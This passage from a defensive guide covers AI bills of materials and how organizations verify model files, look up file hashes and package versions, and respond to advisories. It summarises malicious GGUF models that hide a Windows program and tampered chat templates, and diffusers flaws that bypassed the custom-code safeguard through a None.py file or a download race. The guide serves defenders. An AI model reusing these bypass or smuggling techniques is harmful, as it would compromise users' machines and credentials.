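Neither test helps if the developer changes the model behind its official API. The customer can still save a few hundred answers, with their prompts and settings, on the day of approval and compare them with new answers every month. A difference is a good reason to repeat the safety tests and question the supplier, though it doesn't prove that the weights have changed.

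### Who can check what

| | Files | Weights in memory | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can hash and sign them at release | Can check its own machines | Controls its own API and can test resellers' answers |
| Host | Can compare them with the developer's manifest | Can hash them on the GPU and offer attestation | Controls the routing rules and serving settings |
| Company that deploys the model itself | Can compare them with its approved record | Can hash them on its own GPUs, or require attestation on rented ones | Can inspect its routing rules and serving settings |
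| API customer | Has no files and records "unknown" | Depends on the host's attestation | Can run statistical tests against a local copy, an official API or earlier answers |

A customer who needs more certainty about an open-weight model can download the model and run it on their own or rented machines, which is the case described in the third row. With a closed model, the customer can only look for a provider that offers attestation.

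## Connecting the record to vulnerability scanning

All the checks so far compare a model with something the organization already has, such as a record, a signed manifest or a batch of earlier answers. They can't reveal that a file Northgate approved was later found to be malicious, because the file hasn't changed. That information comes from outside, usually in a security researcher's advisory, and helps Northgate only if somebody connects it to the record.

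Near the end of its template, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that an AI SBOM "by itself is not sufficient for increasing cybersecurity along the supply chain", and that substantial protection requires connecting it to vulnerability scanners, vulnerability management tools and security advisories. The agencies give no measurements to support this, but the reasoning is simple. A stored hash changes nothing until a program recomputes the hash of the model in use, or looks up the stored value in somebody else's list, and a person with the authority to stop the model then acts. Two days after Düzgün published his analysis of the Mir2k and timdedid files, people could still download one of them from Ollama, although its hash was public.

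A program can use the record to look up each file's hash in lists of known malicious files, and each software package's name and version in vulnerability databases.

### Looking up hash values

Düzgün's analysis includes a list of hash values. KIberblick recommends searching for them on servers, in model caches and in internal registries, because they also identify renamed files. A company with good records can search those first, which is quick because nobody has to open a model file. A company without records has to build an index of its files and their hash values, as Triskel Data Deterministic AI suggests in a reply on Hugging Face's forum, in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*. Triskel also points out that Hugging Face has no public interface for finding a file by its hash.

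Larger lists combine the work of many analysts. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many antivirus programs, announced in October 2025 that Hugging Face's file pages now included its findings. According to Hugging Face, its site compares each file's hash with VirusTotal's database and, if VirusTotal has analyzed the file before, shows whether it is clean or malicious.

Often a model's files aren't on any public list. Northgate's private fine-tune, for example, will probably never be on one. Northgate can still look up the base model's files, but only if it has kept that model's manifest along with its own.

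A clean result can also go out of date. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the malicious GGUF files while they were online. A company that looked up the hash only on the day of approval would have found nothing wrong. Companies should repeat the lookup daily for every version they have approved, including those they no longer run, because an old model may have infected a machine before anyone recognized it as malicious.

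File size may be another reason why scanners find nothing. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs every file through a malware scanner at each commit. KIberblick, also citing the company's documentation, reports that it scans only files under 2 GB. A model with nine billion weights, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 GB at four bits per weight.

It is easy to search for the wrong hash. ThreatRoundup's summary for defenders gives a single SHA-256 value, 90bbb476…, which belongs to the Windows program unpacked from the model. The model file itself has a different hash, so a company with an infected model could search all its records for that value and find nothing. Northgate could make the opposite mistake by looking up the hash in its AI SBOM, 8c41d7e2…, which is the hash of the manifest and which no list of malicious files will contain. Northgate has to check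 the individual file hashes in the manifest against those lists. Merkle roots and hashes made from slices are equally useless for this purpose.

A malicious model can also have several hashes. Mir2k replaced both chat templates twice, so each of the two models existed in at least three versions. An advisory that listed only the latest version of each would miss the copies people downloaded on 25 November, which already contained the hidden program.

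An attacker can exploit this by changing one byte for every upload. Programs that examine a file's content are harder to evade this way. Düzgün released one called gguf-radar, which looks for suspicious templates and for data after the end of the model, without running anything. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights, but that file has a new hash and needs its own entry in the record before a checking program will accept it. KIberblick had not tested gguf-radar, which was two days old at the time, and advises readers to inspect its code and run it in isolation.

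### Looking up package versions

Lists of malicious files offer little protection against bugs in the software that loads a model. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several such bugs in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for running models that generate images, video and audio. People download it about seven million times a month. Diffusers is supposed to run a model's own Python code only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found two ways around this restriction, and the GitHub user Vancir reported three more.

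All five have the same cause. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model but decided in a later step which code to load. If the later step found code that the check had missed, the library ran it without the user's approval.

| Identifier | How an attacker gets past the check | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | By adding a file called None.py to a model's repository | 8.8 |
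| CVE-2026-45804 | By changing the repository between two download requests | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | By placing the code in a second repository or in a folder on the user's disk (three variants) | 8.8 |

The first flaw arose when the user didn't name any custom code. The corresponding setting then had the value None, which means "nothing" in Python. The loading step added ".py" to this value and looked for a file called None.py. The check did not build the name this way, so it missed the file. The attacker's file could also return a working model, so the user would see nothing unusual.

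CVE-2026-45804 let an attacker swap files in a repository while diffusers was downloading from it. Unless the user specified a revision, diffusers requested the newest configuration, checked it, and then requested the newest version of everything else. In Zafran's tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository between the two requests. Targeting one particular user is nearly impossible, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly add and remove malicious code until some downloads fell within that window. Specifying a fixed revision prevents this, because both requests then return the same commit. Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. Users who have allowed a repository's code to run may receive a newer version than the one they reviewed. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway.

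Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, three months before Zaban and Shani published their full account. A company could check whether it was exposed by using a scanner to compare its software list with OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages. OSV's entry for CVE-2026-44513, *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), lists the package "diffusers" on PyPI, Python's main package site, and marks every version before 0.38.0 as affected. If the company's list contains diffusers 0.37.1, the scanner reports a match.

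The scanner has to compare version numbers part by part. Version 0.9.0 is older than 0.38.0 because 9 is less than 38, but in alphabetical order "0.9.0" comes after "0.38.0". A program that compared them as text would wrongly mark versions 0.4.0 to 0.9.0 as safe.

Neither lookup can replace the other.

| Problem | Lookup by file hash | Lookup by package name and version |
|---|---|---|
| A Mir2k model file | Finds exact copies after somebody has published the hash | Finds nothing, because the file is not a version of any package |
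| An old version of diffusers | Finds nothing, because the library's files are genuine | Finds every version before 0.38.0 |
| A repository with a malicious None.py | Finds exact copies after somebody has reported them | Shows whether the company's own library would run the file |

In the last case, upgrading the library protects better because it also works against undiscovered malicious repositories. The company can still use the hash lookup to find out whether it downloaded a malicious repository before the upgrade.

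Comparing hashes with the company's own record can miss one variant of CVE-2026-44513. Old versions of diffusers ran custom code from a local folder even if the user had not permitted it. If that code was already in the folder at approval, all the hashes match and the code still runs. For companies that cannot upgrade immediately, OSV recommends checking the folder for unexpected Python files before loading it.

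The package lookup works only if somebody has recorded the library. Northgate's model entry describes the model but doesn't list the software that loads it. The G7 template has a separate element for that software, called infrastructure software, which covers frameworks, third-party libraries and runtime environments.

### From advisory to restored model

Suppose Northgate's engineers have an internal test assistant. Version 0.1 uses a model with a valid signature from its developer. On 25 November an engineer replaces that model with the nine-billion-weight Mir2k model, renames the file and records the change as version 0.2. On the evening of 26 November she downloads the file again because the publisher has updated it, and records version 0.3. Düzgün's advisory appears the next day.

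| Step | What Northgate needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Match the advisory with the records | Hash value and hash algorithm of every file | A search for Mir2k's file name fails because the engineer renamed the file |
| Find other versions from the same source | Model identifier, including the hub address and commit | Version 0.2 goes unnoticed if the advisory lists only the latest hash |
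| Find copies and fine-tunes made from the file | Lineage and dependency relationships | A quantized copy stays in use because its hash is different |
| List the affected deployments | The components of each system, and an inventory of machines | Somebody has to search every server and laptop |
| Block loading | The file hashes and the current approval status | The file matches its record, so the checking program lets it load |
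| Restore the last good version | Version, timestamp, hash values and test report of each earlier release | Northgate restores another infected version, or files it cannot verify |

The hash lookup finds version 0.3. The hub address in the model identifier leads to version 0.2, and a lineage entry leads to a smaller copy that a colleague made for a laptop. The smaller copy probably lacks the hidden program, because conversion software reads only the declared parts of the file, but it may well have kept the malicious template.

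The AI SBOM can show which systems include the model but not which machines run those systems today, so Northgate has to connect it to an inventory of deployments. Logs of every model loaded, with its hash, are even better because they also cover past use.

Blocking the malicious file requires a change to the checking program, because it accepts any file that matches an approved record, and this one does. The G7 template has no element for withdrawing approval, so Northgate needs its own list of blocked hashes that overrides the approved ones. The list only prevents future loading, so somebody also has to stop the copies already running.

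With automatic blocking, if someone adds the hash of a genuine model to the list, by mistake or on purpose, every service that uses that model could fail at its next restart. The list therefore needs the same protection as the record. Northgate could also let the program block test systems immediately but have a person quickly decide whether to block the claims service.

Stopping the model does not clean the machine. ThreatRoundup tells home users to delete the malicious models, but KIberblick advises companies to keep the files until someone decides whether they are needed as evidence. It also recommends looking for traces such as an "ollie" folder, disconnecting suspicious machines from the network, and changing passwords from a clean device. If the hidden program has run, the company should reinstall the system.

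Northgate must also take care to restore version 0.1, the last good version. Version 0.2 came immediately before version 0.3, has a clean chat template and passed the engineer's tests, but it contains the hidden program too. Northgate should get the version 0.1 files from the registry and check that they match their recorded hashes before anyone loads them.

For the diffusers flaws, the company would block containers with old versions of the library, upgrade it, and keep the model. Going back to an older version of the library would not help, because every earlier version is vulnerable.

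### Exploitability statements

A package lookup often produces more matches than people can investigate, and some don't matter. For example, a product may include diffusers but never call the faulty function. Suppliers can explain this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable file that lists a particular product's status for a known vulnerability as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A scanner can then hide the matches that the supplier has ruled out.

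Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) covers sixteen container images in three products, listing thirteen as affected and three as not affected. The image rhaii/vllm-cuda-rhel9 is affected and rhaiis/vllm-cuda-rhel9 is not, although their names differ by a single letter. A customer whose SBOM lists only "Red Hat AI Inference Server" can't tell which status applies, because that product includes images of both kinds.

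Other suppliers may still be investigating. Chainguard, which sells container images, lists one of its diffusers packages as "Under investigation" in its advisory *CGA-2cj4-2mh5-q6mq*. It is sensible to treat such a package as affected until the supplier decides.

A company also has to decide which problems to fix first. MITRE's *CVE-2026-45804* includes a CISA assessment of the flaw, which found that a demonstration of the attack existed, that attackers could not easily automate it, and that a successful attack would give them total control. A company might first fix flaws that attackers can automate, but it should fix this one soon after.

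A VEX statement is still a claim by a supplier, who may prefer to declare a product "not affected" rather than make an expensive repair. Customers should check who signed the statement and exactly which product it covers.

The G7 template covers exploitability in an element called vulnerability referencing. It links to databases or repositories with information about whether attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities in the model or system, which helps users decide whether to deploy it in a particular setting. The agencies suggest that this could be a static link to the supplier's security page. With a link, the supplier can update the information without anyone rewriting and re-signing the AI SBOM. But if it leads to an ordinary web page, a person has to read it, and a scanner cannot use it to filter matches. Suppliers can avoid this by linking to machine-readable statements.

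VEX statements could also cover models. ThreatRoundup recommends supplying a reviewed chat template when starting a model instead of trusting the one in the GGUF file. A company that did this with a Mir2k model could truthfully declare that the malicious template did not affect its service, but not that the file was harmless, because the file would still contain the Windows program.

### Missing identifiers and inconsistent names

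Vulnerability databases have few identifiers for model weights. CVE numbers suit products with flaws that a later version fixes. Mir2k's files have no fixed version, and ThreatRoundup and KIberblick identify the models by repository name and hash instead of CVE number. A scanner that searches only for CVE numbers would therefore miss a model that steals passwords.

Flaws in ordinary software can have several identifiers, but their records don't always match. CVE-2026-44513 is also GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v in GitHub's database and PYSEC-2026-40 in the one for Python packages. GitLab's *GHSA-j7w6-vpvq-j3gm* (2026) marks an advisory for the None.py flaw as withdrawn, although the flaw has its own CVE number. A team that tracked only the withdrawn advisory might wrongly conclude that the flaw was gone.

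The library's name varies as well.

| Source | How it identifies the library |
|---|---|
| OSV's entry for Python packages | pkg:pypi/diffusers |
| OSV's entry based on the CVE record | cpe:2.3:a:huggingface:diffusers |
| Chainguard | pkg:apk/chainguard/py3.11-diffusers-cuda-12.9 |
| Red Hat | The names of the container images that include it |

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-40* (2026) uses the name in the first row, and Chainguard's *CGA-8887-5872-hxpf* uses the name in the third. A scanner has to map these names to the same code. The G7 agencies ask authors to list every identifier a model has, in all formats, but the libraries around the model need the same kind of list.

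Even an entry with the right name may mislead a simple program. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) correctly gives the affected range as everything before 0.38.0, but its separate list of individual versions ends at 0.16.0. A scanner that reads only the list would report version 0.37.1 as safe. Debian's *CVE-2026-45804* has the note "NOT-FOR-US: Diffusers", which means Debian does not consider the flaw relevant to its own packages. A company that installed diffusers from PyPI on a Debian server would still be vulnerable, but would find nothing to fix if it followed only Debian's notices.

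Databases also differ in how quickly they list flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) listed the download flaw on 20 May, eight weeks before NVD's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, on 15 July. The delay did little harm to companies that acted on the first warnings, because another flaw, CVE-2026-44513, had been in the US database since 14 May, and upgrading to 0.38.0 fixed both. But a flaw that is listed late will not always share a fix with one listed earlier, so a company's scanner should use several databases.

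### What the generated records contain

A lookup also depends on what people put in their records. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face. They generated an AI SBOM for each with a free tool from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. The tool also scores each SBOM's completeness out of 100.

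| Group of fields | Maximum points | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the file format | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% |

The average total was 54.3 points, after deductions for missing important fields. No model scored above 68.7. A field can be present without containing useful information. The description field had an entry in 99.99% of the records, but only 211 of those entries were more than a placeholder.

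The result partly reflects what the tool can extract. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in every record. The tool probably failed to extract this information, since it is unlikely that none of almost 98,000 publishers described what their model was for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may influence which fields appear.

The more important problem for detecting swapped checkpoints is that the fields Erfan and colleagues counted include neither a hash value nor a hash algorithm, so a record could score well without containing a hash to compare. The average score of 54.3 therefore doesn't show how many records would reveal a swap. They did find a package URL in every record, which a scanner can search for, but this is of limited use as long as vulnerability databases have few entries for models.

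Completeness scores could lead publishers to neglect file hashes. Under this scoring system, a publisher gains points for describing datasets and limitations, which helps users, but none for adding the hash of every file. An organization that buys or downloads models should therefore ask for the hashes directly and not rely on the total score.

### Evidence that lookups improve security

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that lists the software in an analysis job, records the model's hash, and searches OSV and the US database for known vulnerabilities. They ran it in a simulated research environment on a program that predicts cancer outcomes, and compared it with manual records and an ordinary SBOM. They did not test whether organizations that connect records to scanners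 stop attacks sooner than others, which would be the strongest evidence for connecting them.

Radanliev and colleagues report that 96.2% of the vulnerability matches were correct, so about one in 26 was a false alarm. They also report that manual oversight fell by 63%. These results suggest that automatic matching is practical, at least for a well-organized job in a controlled setting. Precision does not show how many vulnerabilities the pipeline missed, and less manual work does not necessarily mean a faster response to an attack. The evaluation also did not measure whether anyone prevented harm.

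Skeptics of SBOMs argue that companies produce them for customers and regulators and then never use them. Radanliev and colleagues cite research in which SBOM generators produced different lists for the same software, which gives busy security teams a reason to ignore the data.

Some security practitioners emphasize other defenses. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, who credits monitoring for abnormal behavior with detecting the July intrusion into Hugging Face. Jeremy Powell of Sumo Logic, which sells log management, says the defenses that matter are "the unglamorous ones": restricting outgoing connections, separating networks and protecting credentials. Neither was talking about SBOMs, and both companies have a commercial interest. Still, restricting outgoing connections would have stopped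 the timdedid models from fetching their script, even before anyone had published a hash.

The diffusers flaws seem to support the skeptics too. Hugging Face released the fix a week before the 7 May advisory, so a company that installed every update within days was safe before there was an advisory to look up.

Defenders of SBOMs can reply that prompt updates reach only the software a company installs itself. Red Hat's page, for example, still listed thirteen of its sixteen images as "affected". The page dates from 15 July at the earliest, eleven weeks after the fix. A customer that promptly updated diffusers on its own machines could still have been running the old version inside one of those containers. To find it, the customer needs a list of what the container includes.

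The case for keeping records is weaker when the model files are still on disk. At 1.5 GB per second, a processor core can hash 2 TB of models in about 22 minutes, so a company can search its machines for a malicious file without any records. But a search cannot find a model that somebody used for two weeks and then deleted. If Northgate has records and loading logs that include hashes, it can still identify the machines that ran the model and check whether passwords were stolen from them.

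This advantage is lost if nobody checks, so Northgate can test its response with a harmless model file. It gives the file to two test systems, adds the file's hash to the blocked list, and measures how long it takes for both systems to refuse to load it and for the right person to receive the alarm. If that person only finds out by chance three days later, the connection to the record wasn't working, even though the record was complete.
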